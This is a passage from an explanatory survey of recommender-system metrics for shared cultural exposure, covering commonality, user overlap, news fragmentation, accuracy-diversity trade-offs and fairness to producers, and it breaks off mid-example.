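The metric also treats all users as having the same background in the category, so a user who has already seen every West African film in the catalogue counts the same as one who has seen none. Ferraro and colleagues partly defend this, arguing that showing people a category they know can still add to a shared experience, though it may bore those with niche interests.

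Commonality also assumes that each user reads exactly one list, but people return to a streaming service many times. A film in eighth place has an exposure of 0.21 when γ is 0.8, but a user who sees the same list every day for a month, and decides afresh each day how far to read, has a 99.9% chance of seeing it at least once. Commonality can therefore understate the common exposure that a stable list achieves. It also doesn't measure the effect of rotating recommendations, which depends on what each user sees across all the lists.

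The most important limitation is that two users can score well through different items. Suppose the West African cinema category has four films and γ is 0.5. If both users have the same two films at the top of their lists, each has a familiarity of 0.375. If one user has the first two films and the other has the last two, their familiarity and commonality scores are the same as before. Both have learned something about West African cinema, but they have no film in common to discuss. Overlap is guaranteed only when each user sees more than half the category. If each user sees five items, the category can have at most nine.

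Commonality can be high even when users have watched different films. This may be enough if the goal is for everyone to know something of a culture, but it is a defect if the goal is for people to have watched the same thing.

### Tests of robustness

An editor's labels are never complete, and researchers usually have data on only some of a service's users. Ferraro and colleagues therefore tested whether missing labels or users would change which systems look best. They used existing sets of rankings for films and books and 12 recommenders trained on music data.

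One test removed more and more category labels, recalculated commonality each time, and compared the resulting order of systems with the order from the full labels. Agreement fell only slightly, because the missing labels affected all systems alike. It fell more for most of the diversity and fairness measures. NDCG did not change, because it does not use categories.

Real gaps are probably less even, because a database is more likely to lack details of a little-known film than of a successful one. If so, the score of a system that promotes obscure films by women would fall more than that of a system that promotes famous films by women. A test in which every system's score falls equally can't reveal this.

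The other test used random samples of 10% to 90% of users. Ferraro and colleagues conclude that commonality is robust to missing users, which agrees with earlier evidence that geometric means are more stable than ordinary means across samples of users. This robustness is useful for evaluation but hard to reconcile with the idea that every user counts, because a small sample will usually miss a rare user whom the system neglects. If the order of systems is stable anyway, it probably depends on differences that affect many users.

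Neither test shows that commonality measures anything people would recognise as shared culture. Researchers can check NDCG against what users later click or watch. Ferraro and colleagues say they have no such outcome for commonality, so the argument for it depends on public service principles. They also show that commonality is not redundant with NDCG, because the two often rank systems differently.

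### Overlap between pairs of users

A more direct way to measure common exposure is to count the items that users share. *Jaccard similarity* divides the number of items that appear in both of two users' lists by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The Jaccard similarity of two users' recommendation lists is 1 if the lists are identical and 0 if they share no items. Two five-item lists that share two items contain eight distinct items, so their similarity is 2/8, or 0.25. A system's score is the average over all pairs of users. Position doesn't affect the score, so an item ranked fifth in both lists counts as much as one ranked first in both.

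Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, used this measure in a simulation with language models acting as shoppers. After 15 rounds of recommendation and retraining on office products, average similarity ranged from 0.064 to 0.223 across four recommenders, or about 0.6 to 1.8 shared items per pair of five-item lists. Two random lists from that catalogue would share about 0.01 items. The recommender with the most overlap also lost coverage of the catalogue fastest.

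Yang and colleagues treat overlap as a harm, which they call homogenisation, but a public broadcaster might see the same score of 0.223 as a partial success. The measure can't be used to decide between these views because it doesn't depend on what the shared items are.

Overlap also has a fixed relationship with the spread of exposure. If x is the number of users who see an item and there are n users, then the average number of items that two users share is

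Σ x(x−1) / (n(n−1)), summed over all items.

The formula does not depend on which users see which items. With the number of slots fixed, the total is smallest when every item gets the same exposure. In the earlier example with 190 users and 20 films, two users share an average of 1.05 films when one film goes to everyone, 0.39 when ten films divide the slots evenly, and 0.19 when all 20 do. A service that gives every producer equal exposure therefore minimises the overlap between its users, whatever algorithm it uses.

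Commonality doesn't require users to see the same items. This is its main weakness as a measure of shared experience, but it also makes the metric easier to reconcile with fairness to producers. For example, a service could reserve the top half of every list for documentaries and rotate which ones it shows. Every documentary-maker would get the same exposure, and every user would gain some familiarity with the category.

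### Fragmentation in news

Counting only exact article matches understates common exposure to news, because two people who read different reports of an election result can still discuss it. News researchers therefore group articles about the same event into *story chains* and measure *fragmentation*, the extent to which users' recommendation lists cover different stories.

*Recommenders with a mission* defines fragmentation as 1 minus *rank-biased overlap*:

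RBO = (1−s) Σ s^(d−1) × A(d), summed over depths d = 1, 2, 3, …

Here A(d) is the fraction of the top d stories that two lists have in common, and s, like patience, controls how much the lower positions count. The choice of s has a large effect. Two long lists that share only their lead story have a fragmentation of 0.31 when s is 0.5, and 0.74 when s is 0.9.

In RADio, Vrijenhoek and colleagues replace this with the divergence formula from their other measures, applied to the two users' mixes of stories. Fragmentation is 0.72 if two lists of four stories share only their lead story, and 0.94 if they share only the story in fourth place. If the lists share everything except the lead, it is 0.69, only slightly lower than when they share the lead alone.

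Both versions average over pairs of users, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of users. A million users form about 500 billion pairs, so Vrijenhoek and colleagues use a random sample.

On data from Microsoft News, the four neural recommenders had fragmentation scores between 0.884 and 0.905, and random selection scored 0.944. The square root in RADio's formula makes the differences in overlap look small. If shared stories are in the same positions in both lists, they make up about 11% of the weighted content at a score of 0.944 and about 22% at 0.884. The least fragmented neural recommender therefore produced roughly twice as much overlap as random selection.

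The scores also depend on how well software groups the articles. Vrijenhoek and colleagues cluster articles that use similar words within three days of each other, and *Improving and Evaluating the Detection of Fragmentation in News Recommendations* (2023) is devoted to this clustering step. Other studies use a different unit altogether. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) calculates fragmentation from subcategories and ignores position. Under the different units, pairs of football fans would compare as follows:

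| What two users read | Shared article? | Shared story chain? | Shared subcategory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same report of the cup final | yes | yes | yes |
| Different reports of the cup final | no | yes | yes |
| A report of the cup final and news of a transfer | no | no | yes |

A low fragmentation score based on subcategories may mean only that everyone reads about football. Fragmentation scores are not comparable between studies that use different units.

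The right level of fragmentation depends on which of the four models of democracy a recommender follows. High fragmentation is acceptable under the liberal model, but under the participatory and deliberative models it should be low so that citizens follow the same issues. *Recommenders with a mission* also calls for low fragmentation under the critical model, where the goal is to draw the whole society's attention to imbalances of power. RADio's later table sets no target for this model.

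Story chains suit the participatory model particularly well, because in that model people should see the same topics but not necessarily the same articles. But users who read only opposing accounts of the same events would have a fragmentation of 0, so an editor needs a separate measure, such as representation, to see whether they also encounter each other's viewpoints.

### Why popularity produces overlap

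The simplest way to maximise overlap is to give everyone the same list. Ranking by overall popularity does this if the service doesn't remove items a user has already seen, so its average Jaccard similarity is 1 and its fragmentation is 0. Neither metric measures variety within a list, so the scores would be the same even if every item were a thriller from the same studio.

Popularity ranking did not have this effect in the Microsoft News test. It scored 0.892, about the same as the neural recommenders, because it ranked only the articles that the site had originally shown each user, rarely more than 20, instead of one common pool. Many of these articles had one recorded click or none, so their order was often random. No recommender in such a test can show two users the same story unless it is among both users' candidates. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a single most-read list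 would do.

Commonality treats popularity differently, as the catalogue of two dramas (D1, D2), two comedies (C1, C2) and two documentaries (F1, F2) shows. Three users watch two films each, so familiarity is simply the share of a category that a user has watched:

| Films for users 1, 2 and 3 | Average Jaccard similarity | Commonality for dramas | Commonality for documentaries |
|---|---|---|---|
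| D1, D2 for everyone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D1, C1; C1, F1; F1, D1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| D1, D2; C1, C2; F1, F2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F1, D1; F2, C1; F1, C2 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.125 |

If the two dramas are the most popular films, popularity ranking produces the first row. That row has perfect overlap, but its commonality is 0 if the editors chose documentaries. The last row has little overlap, but it is the only one that gives every user a documentary. Popular items raise commonality only when they belong to the chosen categories.

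Users' recommendation lists can have stories in common without simply repeating the most popular ones. *D-RDW* reports that, in tests on Danish news, its method was among the three least fragmented. The mix of political parties in its recommendations was also among the furthest from the mix in the available articles.

### Sharing without knowing it

Commonality, Jaccard similarity and fragmentation all measure whether people see the same content, but not whether they know that others see it too. The research that introduced commonality acknowledges this limitation, drawing on the social theorist Michael Warner, for whom a public exists only when its members are aware of having an experience in common.

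A typical recommender gives users no such awareness. It mixes items everyone receives with personal suggestions and presents them all as chosen for the individual. Two people could hear the same song on the same morning, and each could assume it was a personal suggestion. The metric's creators attribute this to the interface as well as the algorithm, since users can't learn from a better ranking which items they share with others. A service could label the items it shows to everyone, but this wouldn't change its commonality and overlap scores.

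## How the most accurate algorithms score on common exposure and diversity

Researchers usually test for a trade-off by scoring existing recommenders on both ranking utility and a societal goal, then checking whether those that do well on one do badly on the other. For commonality, the result depends on the type of content. More accurate film recommenders tended to score worse, more accurate music recommenders tended to score better, and accuracy made almost no difference for book recommenders.

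### Comparing two rankings of the same systems

*Kendall's τ* measures how far two rankings of the same systems agree. A researcher takes every pair of systems and checks whether both measures put the same one ahead. If S pairs are in the same order and O pairs are in opposite orders, then, without ties,

τ = (S − O) / (S + O).

The four hypothetical systems from the earlier discussion of the Pareto frontier, A, B, C and D, have NDCG scores of 0.50, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.20, and common exposure scores of 0.10, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.60. B and C are the only pair in the same order on both measures. The other five pairs are reversed, so Kendall's τ is (1 − 5)/6, or about −0.67.

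τ takes no account of the size of the gaps. A leads B by 0.05 on NDCG and C leads D by 0.20, but each counts as one pair. A scatterplot with utility on one axis and the societal goal on the other shows these gaps. Neither method shows whether someone could build a better system, which requires an estimate of the Pareto frontier.

### The 2022 film study

Ferraro and colleagues introduced the commonality metric in 2022 and compared it with NDCG. They used ready-made rankings from about twenty recommenders on MovieLens-1M, a public dataset of about a million ratings of 3,900 films by 6,040 users. Their categories included films by women, independent films, non-English films and films from 11 mostly non-Western regions.

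Systems with higher NDCG tended to have lower commonality (τ = −0.448, statistically significant). This value is consistent with a set of 21 systems in which the two metrics ranked 152 pairs in opposite orders and 58 in the same order. BPRMF, a form of matrix factorisation that learns which of two items a user is likely to prefer, had the best NDCG but very low commonality. Random ranking had the worst NDCG but much higher commonality than BPRMF. SVD, another form of matrix factorisation, had the highest commonality.

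Random ranking's advantage may have little to do with what users would see. Commonality multiplies familiarity across users, and exposure falls by a constant factor at each position. A system's score for a category whose films are far down the list therefore depends mostly on how far the average user must read to reach the first of them. If a category has 38 of the 3,900 films, random ranking puts the first one at position 100 on average. A personalised system that puts it at position 500 scores far worse. But with γ at 0.8, a user has only about a one in four billion chance of reaching even position 100, so almost no one would see the category under either system. The difference in scores would matter only if users were very patient.

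### The follow-up with films, music and books

In a 2023 preprint, Ferraro and colleagues repeated the film comparison and added music from Last.fm and books from LibraryThing. They published the journal version in March 2024 as *Measuring Commonality in Recommendation of Cultural Content to Strengthen Cultural Citizenship*. The correlations below come from the 2022 paper and the preprint. The pair counts are reconstructed from those correlations. They assume 21 systems for films and books and leave out a few ties.

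| Comparison | Users | Systems | τ between commonality and NDCG | Pairs in the same order | Pairs in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, 2022 | 6,040 | 21 | −0.448 | 58 | 152 |
| Films, 2023 | 6,040 | 21 | −0.205 | 83 | 126 |
| Music, 2023 | 18,711 | 12 | +0.450 | 46 | 17 |
| Books, 2023 | 7,279 | 21 | +0.072 | 111 | 96 |

The two film comparisons used the same dataset, source of rankings and list of categories. The main difference was that Ferraro and colleagues combined the categories by taking the mean of the commonality scores in 2022 and by using a Borda count in 2023. This probably explains why the correlation fell by more than half. A single category can dominate the mean, whereas every category influences the Borda count, so −0.205 is the better estimate of the relationship across all categories.

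The relationship is also weak. If two measures were unrelated, a comparison of 21 systems would still give a τ beyond ±0.31 about one time in twenty. The new film figure and the book figure are both well within that range. For 12 systems the range is ±0.43, which the music result of 0.450 only just exceeds. Ferraro and colleagues tested many metrics at once, so they used a correction that sets a stricter threshold for significance, which 0.450 would not meet.

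The positive result for music is hard to explain, because the data, the categories and the systems all changed together. The 12 music systems were five methods, each trained in two ways, plus popularity and random ranking. In such a small set, a single bad system can affect the result. For example, if random ranking came last on both measures, it would account for 11 of the 46 pairs of systems that both measures ranked in the same order. The category of female artists was also much larger than the others, although the Borda count limits its influence.

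Both papers nevertheless conclude, in the same words, that "existing high-utility recommendation algorithms under-perform in terms of commonality". The later results do not support this as a general comparison with less accurate algorithms. A weaker claim does hold for films, where the personalised rankings could have scored higher on commonality. Ferraro and colleagues raised the rankings' commonality by mixing in more items from the chosen categories, though this lowered NDCG somewhat.

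Individual diversity had a much more consistent relationship with commonality. For expected ILD, τ was 0.85 for music and 0.78 for books, close to the figure for films. So systems that gave users a wider mix of genres also tended to familiarise the whole population with the neglected categories. However, the film result for α-NDCG went from −0.533 in 2022 to almost zero in 2023, an even larger change than for NDCG.

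### Why correlation does not show what is possible

A negative τ describes only existing systems. Most are designed for utility, and none of those in these studies was designed for commonality. Such systems can show a strong conflict between the two goals even if a different system could do better on both.

Suppose a fifth system, E, is added to the four hypothetical ones, and it has an NDCG of 0.49 and a common exposure score of 0.55. E is close to the best on both measures, and a developer who cared about both would probably choose it. But τ only rises from −0.67 to −0.40, because the two measures still rank A, B, C and D in nearly opposite orders.

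A positive τ can be just as misleading. For example, four systems with scores of (0.1, 0.1), (0.2, 0.2), (0.4, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.4) have a τ of +0.67 because the two weak systems do badly on both measures. A developer choosing between the two good systems still faces a trade-off. The music result could hide a similar trade-off.

### Distance from the Pareto frontier

Rampisela and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by comparing systems with an estimate of the best possible lists. The societal goal in their tests is an even spread of exposure across items. They tested four recommenders on six datasets, each alone and with three re-ranking methods. The most accurate of these 16 versions never had the most even exposure. These results don't apply to common exposure, because spreading exposure evenly across items tends to reduce the overlap between users.

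Even so, the relationship between the two goals varied by dataset, as it did for commonality. The table shows results for the four recommenders without re-ranking on two datasets, QK-video (shared videos) and ML-10M (films). A lower Gini index means more even exposure.

| Recommender | QK-video: NDCG | QK-video: Gini index | ML-10M: NDCG | ML-10M: Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.009 | 0.472 | 0.150 | 0.987 |
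| BPR | 0.029 | 0.807 | 0.160 | 0.945 |
| MultiVAE, an autoencoder | 0.031 | 0.982 | 0.119 | 0.997 |
| NCL, a neural network trained by contrasting similar users and items | 0.038 | 0.966 | 0.167 | 0.969 |

On QK-video, the least accurate recommender spreads exposure most evenly by a wide margin, and τ between NDCG and evenness is −0.67. On ML-10M, τ is +0.67 because the autoencoder is both the least accurate and the least even, but at the top, NCL is still slightly more accurate than BPR while spreading exposure slightly less evenly.

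The conflict on QK-video is not inevitable. On the frontier for that dataset, Rampisela and colleagues found sets of lists that came close to the maximum on both NDCG and evenness. They found the same on Jester, a dataset of jokes. The lists in both cases, however, rely on the hidden data.

Part of this compatibility comes from how NDCG works. In both datasets, the median user has six or fewer relevant items in the hidden data, and each list has ten slots. Once the relevant items are at the top, NDCG is 1 regardless of what fills the remaining slots. The method can therefore fill those slots with obscure items without lowering NDCG, even if users would dislike them all. A measure that counted those slots might show a real trade-off on the frontier.

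Rampisela and colleagues score each system by its straight-line distance from a target point on the frontier. They choose this point with a parameter α, where 0 is the most relevant end of the frontier, 1 is the fairest end, and 0.5 is halfway along the curve.

One of several robustness tests compared the estimated frontier with the true one. The true frontier can be found only for tiny samples, so the test used up to five users, up to five items and three slots per list, and checked every combination. The two frontiers were identical in at least 93% of the samples from each dataset. This supports the estimate, although errors could be larger with thousands of users and items.

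Ranking the 16 real versions by the average of the two scores instead of by the distance changed the winner in 29% of the combinations of dataset and measures. In a second test with artificial recommendations, whose relevance ranged from zero to the maximum, it changed the winner in 74%. Measures that combine relevance and fairness in a single formula were no better as a substitute for the distance. In 73% of cases, the system they ranked first was also the best on relevance alone or on fairness alone.

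Rampisela and colleagues conclude that distance is the more robust approach, but disagreement between two methods doesn't show which is right. Distance can also give strange results when every system has low relevance. On QK-video, the target for NDCG and entropy is close to (1, 1). NCL scores 0.038 on NDCG and 0.507 on entropy, so it is 1.08 from (1, 1). Nearest neighbours scores 0.009 and 0.933, a distance of 0.99, so it ranks higher with about a quarter of NCL's NDCG. Random lists would also rank above NCL, with a distance of about 1.0. Distance works better when the systems differ substantially on both scores.

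### Language models as recommenders

Large language models can recommend items without training on a service's log, so their trade-offs may differ from those of conventional systems. In *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations*, Di Palma, Biancofiore and colleagues (2026) compared ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 with 12 conventional systems on films, music and books. They gave each model a list of items a user liked and asked for 50 recommendations. With a simple request, about 71% of the recommendation lists were too short or contained duplicates. Asking the model to act as a recommender system eliminated the duplicates.

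Di Palma and colleagues report that ChatGPT-4 matched or surpassed the conventional systems and balanced novelty and diversity. For users with little history, both models did better than the conventional systems on accuracy and novelty. This is some evidence that more accurate systems need not be less diverse, but the study measured only aggregate diversity, not the variety in each user's list or the overlap between users. The researchers also left out any recommendation they couldn't match to the dataset's catalogue, so the scores cover only part of what the models suggested. Both models are now several generations old.

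A recommender that doesn't use a log can still have popularity bias. As *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026) points out, bias can also come from a language model's training text, the wording of the prompt and the way the model generates its answer. A famous book may appear often in the training text even if few of a service's users have read it.

Asking language models for diverse recommendations has not been a reliable solution. *Bridging Semantic Understanding and Popularity Bias with LLMs* (2026) tested such prompts on two models using Goodbooks-10k, a dataset of book ratings. The prompts consistently made the recommendations less accurate and failed to counteract popularity bias. The paper's own method, FairLRM, has the model infer how a user's tastes relate to popular and less popular books. It recommended more of the less popular books without the same loss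 of accuracy. How much accuracy fell therefore depended on how the researchers asked for diversity, which is another reason not to treat the correlation among existing systems as a fixed limit.

### Popularity bias in the hidden data

All these comparisons depend on a biased measure of utility. *Towards Robust Offline Evaluation* (2025) describes how logs are skewed towards items that the earlier recommender showed often. A test set made by hiding log entries at random has the same skew.

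Suppose 100 users would enjoy both a famous film and an obscure one. In the held-out part of the log, 40 of them watched and liked the famous film, but only one watched and liked the obscure film. A system that recommends the famous film to all 100 users gets 40 hits, while a system that recommends the obscure film to all 100 gets one. Both serve the users equally well, but the first appears 40 times as accurate.

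On a scatterplot, this bias moves systems that recommend unfamiliar items towards the low-utility end. It can therefore exaggerate the conflict between NDCG and commonality when the chosen categories consist of neglected films. It may also make NDCG and overlap between users look more compatible than they are, because recommending the same famous items to everyone raises both.

One way to check for this bias is to ask users about items missing from the log. Smucker and Chamani (2025), in *Extending MovieLens-32M to Provide New Evaluation Objectives*, collected recommendations from several algorithms and asked 51 active MovieLens users how interested they were in watching each film. They then compared two simple algorithms, Popular, which recommends the films with the most ratings, and Bias, which favours films with high average ratings. Popular scored much higher in an ordinary test on hidden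 log entries, but Bias scored higher when the test used the users' answers instead.

Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, extended this check to 97 versions of common algorithms. They ranked the versions by NDCG on hidden log entries (the ordinary test) and again by NDCG on the users' answers. For finding ten films that users were very interested in watching, τ between the two rankings ranged from 0.17 to 0.29, depending on how they set up the ordinary test. It reached 0.43 for lists of 100 films. A version of SVD ranked first on the users' answers but 40th in the setup of the ordinary test that agreed best with those answers on ten-film lists.

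In the 2022 film study, SVD had the highest commonality but unimpressive NDCG. If SVD was also underrated there, part of the apparent conflict between commonality and NDCG came from the test data. This is uncertain because the two studies may have used different versions of SVD.

Parajuli and colleagues also used KuaiRec, a short-video dataset in which 1,411 users watched almost all of 3,327 videos. It records how much of nearly every video each user watched, leaving almost no missing entries to misinterpret. The ordinary test did even worse on this dataset. τ between its ranking of 123 versions of the algorithms and the ranking from the nearly complete data was negative in every set-up, from −0.17 to −0.59, regardless of which items the algorithms had to rank or what counted as relevant.

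Some of the KuaiRec result may come from the study's design. Parajuli and colleagues treated the share of a video that a user watched as a rating, which may have put some algorithms at a disadvantage. They also had to choose which entries to hide without regard to time. The MovieLens result is limited because the 51 participants judged only films that at least one algorithm had suggested. Neither dataset gives a precise correction for other studies, but both show that hidden log entries can be a poor guide to which system users would prefer.

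Researchers can reduce the bias by testing on data from users who saw randomly chosen items or the whole catalogue, as *Debiasing Message Passing to Mitigate Popularity Bias in GNN-based Collaborative Filtering* (2026) does with three datasets. Few services collect such data, because it means showing people many things they don't want. It is easier to adjust ordinary logs for how often items appeared, or to have a language model judge the missing items. *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) explores the second approach, though a language model may also favour famous items.

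If NDCG is biased enough, even the strongest negative correlation between it and commonality in these studies is compatible with users slightly preferring the systems that score higher on commonality. Suppose NDCG in the 2022 film study agreed with users' real preferences only as well as the best ordinary test did for ten-film lists, with a τ of 0.29. NDCG would then order about 36% of pairs of systems differently from real preferences. It ordered 72% of pairs differently from commonality, so τ between commonality and real preferences could be anywhere from −0.84 to +0.26, depending on how much the two sets of pairs overlap.

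## Why accuracy and diversity come apart

Biased test data explain only part of the conflict between accuracy and other goals. Even with unbiased data, accuracy scores would tend to favour narrow lists, because they add up the value of every item, while most people use only one or two. Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023) modelled this difference in *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations*. In their model, the best list for the user is often varied. A related argument shows when fairness to producers does little harm to users. Neither argument covers common exposure, because its benefits depend on what other people watch.

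### A user who watches one film

In the model, items come in types, such as film genres, and a user wants exactly one type at a time. The system is given the probability that the user wants each type, but not which type the user wants now. Items of the wanted type vary in value, and the system can't predict which are better. Items of any other type have no value to the user. The user looks through n recommended items and uses only the best k.

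If the user consumes every item in the list (k = n), the list's value is the sum of its items' values. The system should then choose the n items with the highest expected values, which all come from the most likely type if the types are otherwise alike. If the user consumes only the best item (k = 1), the value of adding an item depends on what is already in the list, so a good romance adds nothing when the list already has a better one.

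Peng and colleagues illustrate this with a case from the Netflix researcher Harald Steck, in which a user watches romance 70% of the time and action 30% of the time. Suppose the list has ten slots, and the values of films in the wanted genre follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so most are modest and a few are very high. The expected value of the best of a such films is then

H(a) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/a.

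A list with a romances and b action films has an expected total value of 0.7a + 0.3b, and its best film has an expected value of 0.7H(a) + 0.3H(b):

| Romance / action | Expected total value | Expected value of the best film |
|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 | 7.0 | 2.05 |
| 9 / 1 | 6.6 | 2.28 |
| 7 / 3 | 5.8 | 2.37 |
| 5 / 5 | 5.0 | 2.28 |
| 0 / 10 | 3.0 | 0.88 |

The all-romance list has the highest total, but a user who watches one film does 15% better with a list of seven romances and three action films. Having seven romances instead of ten lowers the expected value of the best film from 2.93 to 2.59 on a romance night, but having three action films instead of none raises it from 0 to 1.83 on an action night. The first action film provides nearly three-quarters of the overall gain.

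Accuracy measures give the worse list a higher score. If every film in the wanted genre counts as a hit, expected precision is 0.70 for the all-romance list and 0.58 for the 7/3 list. NDCG has the same bias because it ignores genre. α-NDCG counteracts this by discounting repetition, but a researcher has to choose the size of the discount, whereas in this model it follows from how many items the user can use.

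The model also determines the best order. The a-th romance adds 0.7/a to the expected value of the best film, and the b-th action film adds 0.3/b. A system that always adds the film with the largest gain starts with two romances, then an action film, then two more romances. Wherever the user stops reading, the films seen so far are the best possible list of that length. Variety therefore matters less for impatient users. For example, someone who reads only two items should see two romances.

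### How the best mix depends on the spread of values

The 7/3 mix matches the user's past viewing, so it is perfectly calibrated. This result depends on the exponential distribution. Peng and colleagues prove that, as lists grow longer and k stays fixed, the best share for each type in several common cases is proportional to p^h, where p is the probability that the user wants the type. The exponent h depends on how often very high values occur:

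| Value of films in the wanted genre | h | Best share of romance in a long list |
|---|---|---|
| Either satisfying or not, with a fixed probability | 0 | 50% |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 1/2 | 60% |
| Exponential | 1 | 70% |
| Pareto, with the chance of exceeding x falling as 1/x² | 2 | 84% |

The best amount of variety depends on how much another romance can add to the list. If films are either satisfying or not, a long list almost certainly has a satisfying romance already, so further slots should go to action films. If the value of films to the user follows a Pareto distribution, the next romance could be far better than all the others, so it is worth including more of them. Strong variety is therefore best when many items would satisfy the user, and a narrower list is best when the user is looking for something exceptional.

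These results apply to long lists, and short lists can differ. Suppose a user wants romance 90% of the time and action otherwise, and each film in the wanted genre has a 0.4 chance of satisfying them. The best five-item list contains only romances, while the best ten-item list has seven romances and three action films. The equal split appears only in much longer lists.

The best mix also changes when items of one type are less likely to satisfy the people who want that type. Peng and colleagues give the example of a grocery shop, which stocks more kinds of ice cream than milk although more customers want milk. Almost any milk satisfies someone who wants milk, but people have specific tastes in ice cream. If a milk product satisfies half of milk shoppers and an ice cream satisfies a tenth of ice cream shoppers, a large shop should give about 87% of the space to ice cream. Calibration would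 instead give more space to milk, because people choose it more often.

Recommendations can be varied even when the user uses every item, if the system runs out of good ones. Suppose the chance that a film satisfies the user is inversely proportional to the square root of its rank within its genre. For a long list, maximising the number of satisfying films then gives romance 84% of the slots rather than all of them, because the best action films beat the weaker romances. Maximising the chance of at least one satisfying film splits the slots equally between the two genres.

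### What the model leaves out

The model simplifies in several ways:

- The user wants one type at a time, and each item belongs to one type. Peng and colleagues show that letting users want both of two types doesn't change the equal split for satisfying-or-not items.
- The system knows the probabilities exactly. A real system estimates them from a log, which may understate interest in genres it seldom showed.
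- The user can look through the whole list and recognise the best items. In practice people often stop early or misjudge a film from its description.
- Users don't value variety for its own sake, and the list doesn't change their tastes. Peng and colleagues argue that leaving out a taste for variety strengthens their conclusion, since variety is still best without it.

The theorems show that the way researchers measure accuracy can create a conflict between accuracy and diversity. They do not show how much of the conflict in published comparisons arises this way. Estimating that would require data on how many recommended items people use and how the items' values vary. Evidence from live systems that users with diverse consumption stay longer is consistent with the model but has other possible explanations.

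The model also gives no slots to a genre that users have zero probability of wanting, even if an editor would like people to try it.

### When fairness to producers costs users little

In *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*, Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg (2024) examine when a system can be fair to items without making users worse off. In their model, each user gets one recommendation. A user's score is the recommended item's value to that user divided by the value of their favourite item. An item's score is the total value it provides to the users who receive it, divided by the total value it would provide if every user received it. They measure fairness to users by the lowest user score and fairness to items by the lowest item score. The *price of fairness* is the proportion by which the lowest user score falls when the system must make the lowest item score as high as possible.

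The price depends on how much users' tastes differ. Suppose there are two songs, and each user values one at 0.9 and the other at 0.1:

| Share of users who prefer each song | Price of fairness |
|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 |
| 75% and 25% | 16% |
| 100% and 0% | 44% |

When users split evenly between two songs, giving everyone their favourite is already the fairest result for the songs. With a 75/25 split, the fairest result requires giving each user in the majority the less popular song 18% of the time. If everyone prefers the same song, each user has to get the other one half the time. Greenwood and colleagues prove that when two groups of users rank any number of items in opposite orders, users lose less utility to item fairness if the groups are closer in size.

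They also prove that requiring a system to find an audience for every item can hurt new users. A system with no data on someone may assume that they have average tastes, which look weaker than anyone's real tastes because likes and dislikes cancel out. Giving this person an unpopular item then seems to do little harm, so the system can give new users the items that nobody wants, even if its goal is to protect the worst-off user. In the worst case, new users lose almost all the value that a well-informed system would have given them under this fairness rule, compared with at most half when there is no such rule.

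Greenwood and colleagues tested both results with a recommender for computer science preprints on arXiv. They estimated how much 20,512 authors would value 14,307 papers from 2020 by comparing the papers' text with the authors' earlier work. In random samples of 200 papers and 500 authors, the worst-off user lost little until item fairness reached about 90% of its maximum, after which the loss grew steeply. The loss was larger in groups of authors with similar interests, as the theory predicts.

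When the researchers treated 10% of the authors as unknown, adding a fairness rule didn't widen the average gap between them and well-understood users. This is only mildly reassuring, because the unknown authors already did badly without the rule and had little left to lose. The values in this experiment were also estimated from text and only weakly predicted later citations, so the experiment shows the loss in predicted relevance, not in what readers would have found useful.

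### Fairness with more than one slot

Real services recommend several items at once. In *Equity by Design*, Seputis, Timans and Verma (2026) repeated the comparison with one, five and ten recommendations per user, on film ratings, Amazon reviews and synthetic data. They required every producer to be shown a minimum number of times. This requirement barely lowered users' utility when each user got one recommendation, but with ten, setting the minimum as high as possible lowered average user utility by 15–25%.

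Seputis and colleagues attribute the difference to the supply of good matches. If users' tastes are diverse, the system can usually find someone for whom a given producer is close to a first choice. Filling ten slots is harder because the lower ones go to weaker matches and the losses add up. They suggest that the loss is greatest when users favour the same few producers, which agrees with Greenwood and colleagues' theory.

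The result for one slot per user may be trivial on the film data, which has 943 users and 1,680 films. If the test used all of them, the 943 slots could not cover every film, so the highest possible minimum across films was zero and the rule imposed no constraint.

The loss of utility at ten slots also depends on how many films people watch. Seputis and colleagues measure utility by adding up the relevance of all ten items, an objective of the kind that Peng and colleagues criticise. With all the film data, the highest possible minimum is five showings per film, or 8,400 in total. Nine slots per user provide 8,487 showings, enough to meet that minimum and leave the tenth slot for each user's favourite film. If users watch only one film and the system knows their favourite, full fairness need not leave them worse off. If the system is unsure which film is their favourite, the other nine slots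 matter more, because one of them might have held a better film.

This solution may not satisfy the producers. Putting films in slots that nobody uses does little harm to users, but for the same reason the films get exposure without viewers, and a musician or film-maker who is paid per play would gain nothing.

### Why common exposure is different

Fairness to producers already makes users' lists depend on one another, but in the framework of Do and colleagues each user's utility still depends only on that user's own list. This assumption no longer holds with common exposure, because what one person gets from a film can depend on what others watch.

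In *Solidarity in Consumption*, Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit (2000) define a *solidarity good* as one that becomes more valuable as more people enjoy it. Their examples include popular films, presidential debates and the Super Bowl, which give people something to talk about at work. A *solitary good*, such as a morning cup of coffee, is worth the same whatever others do. Whether a good is solidary or solitary depends partly on the person, since a football fan may want company for the match while someone else prefers to watch it alone.

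The extra value of a solidarity good is an *externality*, an effect on other people that the person choosing need not consider. Someone who watches a debate makes it slightly more worthwhile for colleagues to have watched it. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit argue that the benefits can extend to people who didn't watch, if shared experiences make citizens more willing to help each other. A score based only on one user's list and tastes includes neither benefit.

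For example, suppose two colleagues, Ana and Ben, will each watch one film tonight. Ana values a thriller at 10, a comedy at 8 and a musical at 4. Ben values the musical at 10, the comedy at 8 and the thriller at 4. If they watch the same film, talking about it tomorrow is worth another 3 to each of them.

| Ana watches | Ben watches | Benefit to Ana | Benefit to Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
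| Thriller | Musical | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Comedy | Comedy | 11 | 11 | 22 |
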